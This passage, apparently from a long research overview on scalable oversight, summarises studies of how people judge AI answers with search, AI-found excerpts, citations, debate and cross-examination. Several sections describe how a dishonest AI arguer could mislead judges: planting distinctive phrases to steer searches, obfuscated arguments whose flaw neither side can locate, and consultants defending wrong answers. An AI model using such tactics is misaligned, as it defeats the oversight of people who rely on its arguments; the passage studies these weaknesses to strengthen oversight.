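The rises for true articles in the second and fourth rows could be due to chance, so those two break-even points are especially uncertain. Among true articles, searching mainly helped with those from low-quality sites, which people had reason to doubt. In most of the experiments, it made little or no difference for those from mainstream sites, perhaps because most people already believed them.

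In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their answer to false. The effect of searching was nearly as large in the third experiment, which used the same articles three to five months later, when fact-checks and better reporting had had time to appear.

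### How the query and the source affect the verdict

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Among people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one news site that the ratings company NewsGuard considered unreliable, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true article.

Searchers believed false articles more than non-searchers did when at least a tenth of the links in their results were unreliable, but not when they saw only very reliable sites. This comparison can't prove that bad results caused the false beliefs, because the study did not assign results at random and people who get worse results may differ in other ways. There was also no sign that good results made people better than non-searchers at rejecting false articles.

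Copying a false article's exact headline or web address into a search greatly increased the risk of finding unreliable sources. Of the queries that did this, 77% returned at least one, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arises because a headline leads back to its own article, but after Aslett and colleagues removed that article from the results, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

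One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable sources write about famine but seldom call it engineered. Unreliable sources appeared in the results for 63% of queries that included "engineered famine", but for none that used "famine" without "engineered". Aslett and colleagues note that some low-quality publishers repeat distinctive phrases and encourage readers to search for them. A dishonest arguer could do the same to steer the judge towards chosen evidence while appearing to invite an independent check.

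Copied headlines cannot be the full explanation, because they made up only about 9% of queries. They account for roughly a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable source, based on these figures. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalyses the same data and concludes that how people search affects their trust in a fake article more than whether they search.

Other information may help more than an instruction to search. The preregistered experiments in *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that people were better at telling true news from false when they could read the full article instead of only its headline and opening, and when they knew its source. Belief in both true and false news again rose when they were encouraged to search. In an interview for Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford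 said that quite a few participants in his study of search tools had used them instead of reading the article.

The size of the effect in the news experiments is uncertain, partly because the fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The effect was weaker for articles that they most agreed were false, so some of the apparent errors concerned articles that professionals also found hard to classify. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the people told to search dropped out, compared with 20% of the others. Those who remained had similar backgrounds, but they may have differed in ways the survey did not measure.

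### Looking up the source instead of the claim

Professional fact-checkers also search the web, but they start by asking who is behind a site. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and twenty-five undergraduates evaluate websites for *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019). The historians and students tended to stay on a site and judge it by features such as its logo, domain name or professional appearance. The fact-checkers soon left the site and looked up its source in new tabs. They reached better-founded conclusions in much less time.

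This habit, called lateral reading, avoids the problem with "engineered famine" because a query about an article's publisher doesn't use the article's own phrases. A publisher with a poor record has often attracted criticism, even if nobody has examined its latest claim.

Teachers can pass on some of this skill. Wineburg and colleagues reported a trial in 2022 in which high school classes in an American school district had six lessons on lateral reading. Their students improved more at judging the credibility of online material than students in comparable classes without the lessons. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, and they measured performance on short assessments, which does not show that the habit lasts.

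These results are compatible with those of Aslett and colleagues, who gave people only brief guidance on finding evidence and say that lateral reading deserves further testing. Popular versions of the advice can lose the distinction. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism research, describes media-literacy advocates telling people to open new tabs "to seek confirmation or debunking". A reader could do that by pasting a headline into each tab.

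Lateral reading is harder to apply to an AI system's answer. Looking up who made the model tells a judge little about whether a particular answer is right. The judge can look up any sources the answer cites and the publishers of the pages that the search returns. But many mistakes in the law and surgery questions could come from misapplying a rule to the facts of a case, and a reliable website may state the rule without making clear how it applies to that case.

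### When search corrects a judge

Searching sometimes corrects false beliefs. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic, rated the videos' credibility, searched the internet and rated them again. The average credibility rating for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a study of whether search results help people notice false statements by AI models, cites research from 2024 in which people who looked up related information judged headlines more accurately than people who did not.

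The YouTube viewers already doubted the videos before they searched, whereas the freelancers had good reason to trust GPT-4. Both groups ended up more convinced of what they had leaned towards, which fits confirmation bias. But poor search results can also overturn a correct first impression. Many of the newsreaders who had correctly rejected a false article changed their minds after searching.

Search is most likely to correct a judge when a reliable source covers the exact point on which the answers differ and the judge can find it without using the arguer's phrases. For the funeral sentence, a dictionary did this in one query. A judge can make this more likely by searching before seeing the AI's answer, including both possible answers in the query, and deciding in advance what a page would contain if the favoured answer were wrong. Nobody has tested this combination with judges of AI arguments.

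AI-written pages may weaken even careful searches. Aslett and colleagues finished collecting data in 2021, before chatbots made fluent text almost free to produce. A single model can now write hundreds of pages that repeat a claim in different words, and a judge who counts agreeing pages would mistake them for separate sources. The AI system under evaluation may also have learned its answer from the pages the search returns. Agreement between the system and those pages then adds little evidence, because the system would repeat any error in them.

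## Evidence that an AI assistant finds for the judge

Few judges can spend twenty minutes researching every question, and many search badly. An AI assistant can do the search and pass on what it finds. It can also explain what the evidence means, give a verdict on the claim and attach a confidence score. The designer has to decide how much of this the judge should see.

### From search results to a verdict

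Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built such an assistant at Google DeepMind. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations by people who had checked facts step by step. The assistant checks one sentence at a time. In one example, it splits a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs each day. It then searches the web and copies out excerpts. According to one, adults need 40 mg a day, and according to another, 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. The assistant then reasons about each claim and rates both claims, and the sentence as a whole, as accurate.

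Software confirms that each excerpt appears word for word in the search results, as it does for certified quotations, but no similar check confirms the reasoning or the verdict. For the confidence score, Jain and colleagues ran the assistant fifty times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and calculated the percentage of the rest that gave the most common verdict. A score of 95% therefore means that 95% of the usable outputs gave the same verdict, but the scores also matched the assistant's actual accuracy fairly well.

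A judge who relies on this assistant gives up one advantage of searching alone, which is choosing the queries, pages and excerpts. None of the assistants in the experiments below was trying to deceive anyone, so the results cover only unintentional mistakes.

### Ten groups and one assistant

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The assistant rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for online workers without its help.

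The workers did better than the assistant when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 62% or lower, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 89.3% by accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and leaving the other sentences to people. However, they chose that threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

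They then asked whether the assistant could help people with the 280 sentences on which it was the weaker judge. They divided new workers into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group had no assistance, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. Everyone could do their own research online. The table shows the average accuracy of individual workers in five of the groups.

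| What workers saw | Accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and excerpts | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Results, excerpts, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

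The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy of 60.5%. One caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendices give 67.3%, which matches the breakdown.

Only the group shown results and excerpts was significantly more accurate overall than the unassisted group (*p* = 0.023). The excerpts improved accuracy when the assistant's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Workers who also saw the reasoning and verdicts improved more when the verdict was right, but did so much worse when it was wrong that their overall improvement was not statistically significant. They over-relied on the assistant even though the display warned that the verdict could be incorrect.

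A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without reasoning. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong, but by amounts that chance could explain.

Workers who saw two opposed outputs did not over-rely on the assistant, but they also did not become more accurate when it was right. Jain and colleagues point out that this display contained twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides. Plain search results had just as little effect on accuracy, although workers who saw them spent the most time on each sentence.

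Jain and colleagues counted the assistant as right or wrong according to its final verdict, not the accuracy of its excerpts. If the assistant finds an accurate page but misreads it, its verdict is wrong, but a worker who relies on the excerpt still reaches the right answer. Some of the good result for excerpts, 64.0% in the table, may come from such cases. The experiment does not show how workers fare when the excerpts themselves are misleading, which matters most when an assistant selects evidence to deceive.

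### Passages or explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern with a weaker model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 online workers twenty claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool each other. One group of sixteen saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs a search program had found in Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had read those paragraphs. A fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

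| What workers saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. Explanations took about one minute per claim, while passages took about two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help.

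Adding the passages to the explanation did not solve this. When the explanation was wrong, people who had both the explanation and the passages were right only 43% of the time, while people who had only the passages were right 54% of the time on the same claims. Those who had both probably did read the passages, since they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim. The groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as the results of Jain and colleagues.

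Workers' comments suggest why the benefits of the two kinds of help don't simply add together. Many who trusted the explanation wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, and some wrote this even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. A quotation can make a conclusion more credible to a reader who doesn't check whether the quotation supports it.

When people had only the explanation, about 41% of their correct rejections of wrong explanations came from noticing that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled this false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx. If a model contradicted itself less often, readers would have fewer signs that it was wrong.

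The two-sided explanations largely removed over-reliance, but they lowered accuracy by 14 points on the claims where the single explanation was right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins. The explanation against it correctly ranked him fifth, while the one in favour repeated that he was third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader without the passages could not tell which ranking was made up. In about 42% of cases, people with two explanations chose the side that seemed more convincing.

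Workers who saw passages were more confident than those who saw only explanations, whether their answers were right or wrong. The passages led to fewer wrong answers on the misleading cases, but workers were more confident in the wrong answers they still gave. Jain and colleagues also asked their workers how confident they were but did not analyse the replies, so we don't know whether their excerpts had the same effect.

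Neither display can make up for a poor search. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. GPT-3.5's explanation was right for 80.4% of those claims and 67.6% of the rest. Judges with any kind of help were also less accurate when evidence was missing.

### When it pays to show the verdict

The break-even formula from the first section gives how reliable an assistant must be before its conclusions help more than they harm. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, replacing passages with an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when the explanation was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. Assuming these effects would be the same for a better or worse model, explanations would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 70% of them were right. The same calculation for Jain and colleagues, comparing excerpts alone with excerpts plus reasoning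 and verdicts, gives about 74%.

A judge may add nothing to an assistant that reliable. GPT-3.5's explanations were right on 78% of the 200 claims, but people who read them were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every explanation. On the figures in the table, explanations are the best choice for accuracy only in the narrow range where the model is right about 70% to 73% of the time. Below that range, people do better with passages, and above it, they do better deferring to the model. These thresholds are rough, because they come from groups of sixteen people and assume that more reliable models are no more persuasive when they are wrong.

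This calculation also explains why the best display changes when the work is divided according to the assistant's confidence. People then judge the sentences on which the assistant is least reliable, where its verdicts do the most harm. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays worked better than excerpts on sentences where the assistant was more confident, but the assistant alone was even more accurate on those sentences.

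### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues next opened the version with results and excerpts to all previous participants, to collect enough ratings for a majority vote on each sentence. When they combined these votes with the assistant's confident verdicts, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%. This was significantly higher than the 89.3% with unassisted votes, but the unassisted votes came from the first round of the study, when the workers had less practice.

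A later wave of experiments tested four groups of about 470 people from the same pool at the same time. By then, many of the workers had experience with fact-checking tasks. Their unassisted accuracy was 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% on the 280 difficult sentences, up from 67.3%.

The excerpts no longer made a measurable difference to these practised workers. The full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0% (*p* = 0.004). The same display had made no overall difference to less practised workers. A better judge starts with more correct answers that it can change to wrong ones, as the larger model judge did when it consulted the unreliable oracle.

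With majority votes, dividing the work between people and the assistant now gave 90.3% accuracy without excerpts and 90.5% with them. Practice may therefore account for much of the earlier rise to 91.3%. However, people could join more than one group in this wave, so those in the unassisted group may have learned from the assistant while in another group.

Jain and colleagues also offered separate groups of workers double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus made unassisted workers more accurate on the sentences where the assistant was wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without the bonus), perhaps because they tried harder. It did not reduce over-reliance among workers who saw reasoning and verdicts. Among workers offered the bonus, excerpts still seemed to help slightly (72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for unassisted workers), but chance could explain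 the difference.

### An answer without its sources

An assistant can also give the judge an answer without any sources to inspect. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary web search. In the study, 90 people chose delivery vehicles by finding which car in each of five pairs had more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a conventional search engine. The others used GPT-3.5, which did not search the web and answered in plain text without links.

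People using GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using GPT-3.5.

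All 51 people who used GPT-3.5 chose the car that its answers favoured. Of the thirty who asked a single question, twenty-three received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car, while the other seven received a right answer. Most of the twenty-three had pasted the task's question into the tool, whereas most of the seven had rephrased it. All eleven people who asked four or more questions received accurate answers. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about the car or the measurement. Afterwards, people rated GPT-3.5 as no less reliable than the search engine.

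In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues marked doubtful numbers in the answers. All 120 participants used GPT-3, an older model that outputs a probability for each piece of text it writes. One group saw unmarked answers. Another saw numbers highlighted in red if their probability was 50% or less and in green if it was higher, and a third saw only the red highlights. On a final task designed to produce an error, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone.

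The highlighting worked mainly because it led people to ask again. Among people who compared both cars in a single question, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up on the difficult task, compared with 2 of 19 without it. The experimenters made sure follow-ups would help by giving GPT-3 the correct measurements for every question except the first in the final task. As a result, the red marks usually appeared on real errors, and a second question usually corrected them. No red marks would appear if a model were confidently wrong, and a second question would seem to confirm a mistake if the model repeated it.

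These details may explain why confidence information helped here but not in the study by Jain and colleagues. A judge who sees a red number knows what to check next. A low score for an entire verdict doesn't identify the doubtful step, and nearly all the difficult sentences in that study had similarly low scores, so workers couldn't use the scores to decide which verdicts to reject.

### Citations that few readers check

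Many AI search tools attach links to their answers. In principle, the judge can follow a link to check a claim, but people may treat the link itself as evidence without following it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how much they trusted them. Adding reference links increased trust equally whether the links were valid or were broken, invented or otherwise invalid.

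The same experiment found that highlighting lowered trust even when it marked text as highly certain. This doesn't contradict the results of Spatharioti and colleagues, because Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share an answer, not whether people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Lower trust is an improvement only when the answer is incorrect.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded how often people looked at the citations in a chatbot's answers. Their 303 participants each asked the chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants received relevant pages, which a Google search found after the chatbot wrote its answer. The others received random pages from searches for earlier participants' questions.

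Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 points less. The gain from random citations, about 0.13 points, is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. Their participants were therefore somewhat better than Li and Aral's at telling good citations from bad ones.

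Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. Even this overstates how much they verified, because moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check, even if they didn't open the page. People who had five citations were more likely to check at least one during the experiment (58%) than those who had one (25%).

When people checked a random, irrelevant citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). But their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall measurably. An irrelevant link is evidence about the whole system, just as a false assertion is evidence about an arguer, but these participants seem to have counted it only against the answer that contained it. People who checked also gave lower ratings in general, so their doubt may have led them to check rather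 than resulted from checking.

With a link, the judge has to open a page and find the relevant passage, whereas an excerpt shows them the passage directly. This may be one reason the excerpts in the study by Jain and colleagues improved accuracy. But nobody in these citation experiments had to decide whether an answer was right, so the experiments cannot show how much accuracy judges lose when they don't open links.

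### The same approach on other tasks

Fact-checking suits this kind of help because a short excerpt can often settle a claim. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues that Rishub Jain led, tested a wider range of tasks. It used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including specialist science, long stories and conversations that might involve deception. After the researchers excluded one set that was too easy for GPT-5-mini, the model answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority vote of unassisted people was right on 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the model and the people according to confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

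One reason is that people had little to add. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of assistance on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI's preferred answer was right. When that answer was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, although people did no worse with help than without it. Participants tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

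In the other kind of assistance, the AI split each question into smaller ones, left those it was unsure about to people, and combined all the answers. This helped with questions that divided naturally, such as those that several searches could answer, but it failed on the questions about deception. For a conversation about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether a speaker was behaving suspiciously, so the people answering them had no reason to look for deception.

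Xu and colleagues did not test excerpts without conclusions, the display that worked best in the fact-checking study. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so these questions would be hard for any system that calls on people only when the AI is unsure.

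## Cross-examination

Cross-examination gives the judge more of the arguer's statements to compare with earlier ones. Unlike quotations, test results and web pages, it offers nothing besides the arguer's word. It needs no outside source and little software, so a judge can use it on almost any question.

Questioning takes three forms. The judge can question the arguer. One arguer can question the other while the judge listens, as a lawyer questions the other side's witness. Or one arguer can question a copy of its opponent that has seen only the earlier part of the debate, and quote the copy's answer to the judge.

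### What a consistent answer proves

Cross-examination can expose contradictions, which show that at least one of the arguer's statements is false, but it can miss errors that the arguer repeats consistently. For example, a model that has learned the wrong meaning of the Lojban word *krixa* will give that meaning every time a judge asks, so the judge needs a dictionary to find the mistake.

How much a judge can learn from a model's consistency depends on why the model makes mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions, and a judge asks each question again in a fresh conversation. When the model is right, it repeats its answer 95% of the time. If its wrong answers are guesses, it might repeat them only 60% of the time. A repeated answer is then right 83% of the time, while a first answer that the model later changes was right only 27% of the time. But if the wrong answers come from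 settled false beliefs, the model might repeat those 95% of the time too. Both figures are then 75%, so asking again doesn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones.

Questions are more useful when the answer points to something outside the conversation, such as a passage, a web page or an input that should make a program fail. The main argument for letting arguers question each other is that an opponent who has read the story knows which passage to ask for, which the judge in the Pashkov consultancy didn't.

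### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

In 2019, an OpenAI team held debates between people on physics puzzles that experts can solve but that confuse most people. In free-form debates, the dishonest side could avoid a difficult question by calling it ambiguous and asking new ones. It could also propose a wrong framework first and then fill it with true statements. The team therefore made both sides state an answer with supporting claims, and the debate then moved to one disputed claim at a time, as in the prime-counting game.

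Ambiguous words still caused problems. For example, a dishonest debater might say that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It could support this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The word "between" leaves open which range includes 5.

| Which range includes 5 | "Three primes between 0 and 5" | "Two primes between 5 and 10" | Adding the two counts |
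|---|---|---|---|
| Both | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | Wrong, because it counts 5 twice |
| Only the lower | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7) | Valid |
| Only the upper | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Valid |
| Neither | False (2, 3) | False (7) | Wrong, because it leaves out 5 |

No single meaning makes the whole argument correct, but the debate follows only one claim. The opponent lists 2, 3 and 5 if the honest debater disputes the first claim, and 5 and 7 if the honest debater disputes the second. Either list looks right to a judge who sees only that part of the argument.

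Asking the dishonest debater what it means doesn't help, because by then it knows which claim is under dispute and can choose the meaning that saves that claim. The team's solution was to question a copy of the debater from before the dispute. The dishonest debater first commits to its two claims. The honest debater disputes the second, and the dishonest debater defends it by counting 5 and 7. The honest debater then asks which range includes 5, putting the question to a copy that has seen only the two claims.

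The copy has no information about which claim the honest debater went on to dispute. If it answers "only the lower", the honest debater can show the judge that the opponent has since counted 5 in the upper range. If it answers "only the upper", the second claim is true but the first is false, so the honest debater goes back and disputes the first. If it answers "both", the honest debater points out that the total counts 5 twice. Nobody can predict which terms will matter, so a debater would have to define every term at the start to avoid this problem.

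With an AI debater, the software only has to rerun the model on a shortened transcript. People cannot forget what they have heard, so the researchers gave each human debater a teammate who knew only the debater's notes up to the earlier point. The debater and the teammate both answered the question, and a member of the other team guessed which answer was the teammate's. A correct guess won the debate for the guesser's team. If the two answers meant the same thing, the guess should have been no better than chance.

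Readers of the team's report noticed that a side that expected to lose would gain by asking any question, because even a coin toss wins half the time. One reader suggested allowing only yes-or-no questions, with the questioner winning if the two answers differed. But a debater could then ask something so obscure that two honest teammates would disagree.

The team also extended the analogy with complexity theory. With perfect players, questioning earlier copies of a debater expands what a judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are too long for anyone to write out. The questions force a debater to keep to one version of such a proof, because copies that cannot coordinate will contradict each other unless they all describe the same version.

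### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, the team described a kind of argument that defeats this method. An obfuscated argument, as they called it, is a long, complex case for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither knows which.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that nobody has split into smaller factors. Quick mathematical tests prove that such factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater denies that they exist, picks a suitable number *X*, and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one would be able to find the factors.

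Questioning an earlier copy of the debater doesn't help here. The copy gives the same meaning for "factor" and the same value for *X*, because the argument doesn't depend on a shifting definition. Nor does it help to question the dishonest debater directly, since it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

The team did not expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest proof is much simpler than finding the factors. But they found they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. In these arguments, nobody could tell at the early branching points which half contained the mistake.

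The judge can still check steps at random, but this is slow. Suppose the judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step. If the judge checks 20 steps and all are correct, confidence that the argument is sound should rise only from 50% to 56%, because a flawed argument would pass that test 80% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a false step, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed only about 20 queries for a million-bit question because they assumed that an opponent could always point to the error.

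Honest arguments can also be long, and a dishonest debater can object that one of the steps must be wrong without saying which. The judge sees much the same exchange whether the argument is honest or dishonest. The team concluded that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong. A later theoretical protocol aims to avoid the problem, but it assumes that small changes in the probabilities of individual steps do not change the answer.

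### What people draw out of a model by asking

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provided evidence that ordinary questioning works. People who chatted with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examination contributed. Some participants asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, or asked for detailed reasoning. Others presented each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between.

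Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a different pattern on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, where participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. A replication found the same pattern. This suggests that many successes came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. It doesn't show that the extra exchanges did harm, because people may consult the model more when a question is hard.

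That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person has no skill at detecting errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person uses the model's answers instead of guessing, the combined score is 79%, 14 points above the model's. If the model improves to 95%, the combined score is 97%, and the person adds only 2 points. Recchia and colleagues add that this explanation doesn't account for the improvement Bowman and colleagues found on QuALITY, where reading skills may have helped.

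In their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people could not answer, so that prior knowledge would help little. Participants could ask GPT-3.5 their own questions, regenerate its replies or restart the conversation. They received instructions in the strategies Bowman and colleagues described, and spent about seven minutes on each question. Their final accuracy was 71%, four points below the model's own, so even with this training they did no better than someone who always accepted the model's answers.

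Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. They answered 72 of these correctly, or 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. Judging by the overall figures, they answered about 82% of the other questions correctly.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant answered correctly even though the model's answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together further information by asking in different ways, or did both. In another 20, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation and did not overtly contradict itself afterwards. In six of the remaining twelve, the participant learned nothing useful, and in four others the participant seems to have chosen the right answer by mistake. Probing accounts for most of the successes, but it corrected only about a fifth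 of the model's 192 wrong answers.

Half of the participants had read the model's arguments for both answers before they began asking questions. On average, this group multiplied their odds on the model's preferred answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others, which fits the group's better accuracy when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues point to a similar result in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used weaker AI models as judges. Adding an opponent to open consultancy gave no consistent overall benefit but helped when the model under evaluation was wrong.

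The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to imitate each participant's style of questioning on 72 new questions. Most participants' conversations helped little, but one person's raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That person had unusually long conversations, which seem to have worked by making the model reconsider its first answer. Giving a model more time to think is useful, but it would not expose a model that already has the correct answer and hides it.

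### Who asked the questions

Khan and colleagues ran consultancies about stories the judges could not read. Some judges read a finished statement, and others could question the consultant. Recchia and colleagues report that the two versions gave similar results. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the judge's questions, and it suggests the effect is small. A consultant defending a wrong answer can respond to a request for evidence with another quotation it chooses.

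Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, let judges ask questions over three rounds in both debate and consultancy. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block viral particles less effectively than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and had reference material to cite. In debate, judges could question either debater. In consultancy, they could question the single consultant, who was randomly assigned a true or false position to defend.

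Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. The consultancy figures average two large, opposite changes, which can be calculated from the detailed results. The share of correct judgments rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. In 140 cases, the judge began with the correct answer and the consultant argued the opposite. About half of those judgments ended up wrong, even though the judge could ask any question.

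Consultancy also produced more false confidence than debate. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by about 20 points in consultancy and 10 in debate. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy. On the usual version of this scale, a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did.

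Debate also helped judges with sceptical views, but so did consultancy, and the 4.7-point difference between them could be due to chance. The published version of the study adds human judges who assessed claims about climate change. In it, Rahman and colleagues report that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges had no hidden source to ask about, and only those in consultancy could ask questions. Judges in debate read a finished exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Accuracy still rose in debate but not in consultancy, so the debaters' replies to each other helped even without questions from the judge. The study's 507 human decisions cover five conditions, including group discussions, so the comparison between debate and consultancy uses only some of them.

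AI judges were no better at questioning. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, judged the same topics without being told what to believe. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after it questioned the consultant. It also fell after debates, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain that drop.

| Experiment | Who asked questions | What the arguer could read that the judge could not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
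| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | The judge, in one of two versions | The story | Little difference between versions |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | The judge | Nothing | 55% before, 71% after |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | The judge, to either debater | Reference material on the claim | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | The judge | Reference material on the claim | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
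| Carro and colleagues, debate | Nobody | Nothing | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | The judge | Nothing | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

Recchia and colleagues let the model favor its own answer, which was usually right, so the rise in accuracy in their study mostly reflects judges deferring to the model. In the two studies that assigned the consultant's answer at random, questions from the judge did not raise accuracy. None of these experiments gave the debaters a formal right to question each other or an earlier copy of a debater.

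### What courts have learned

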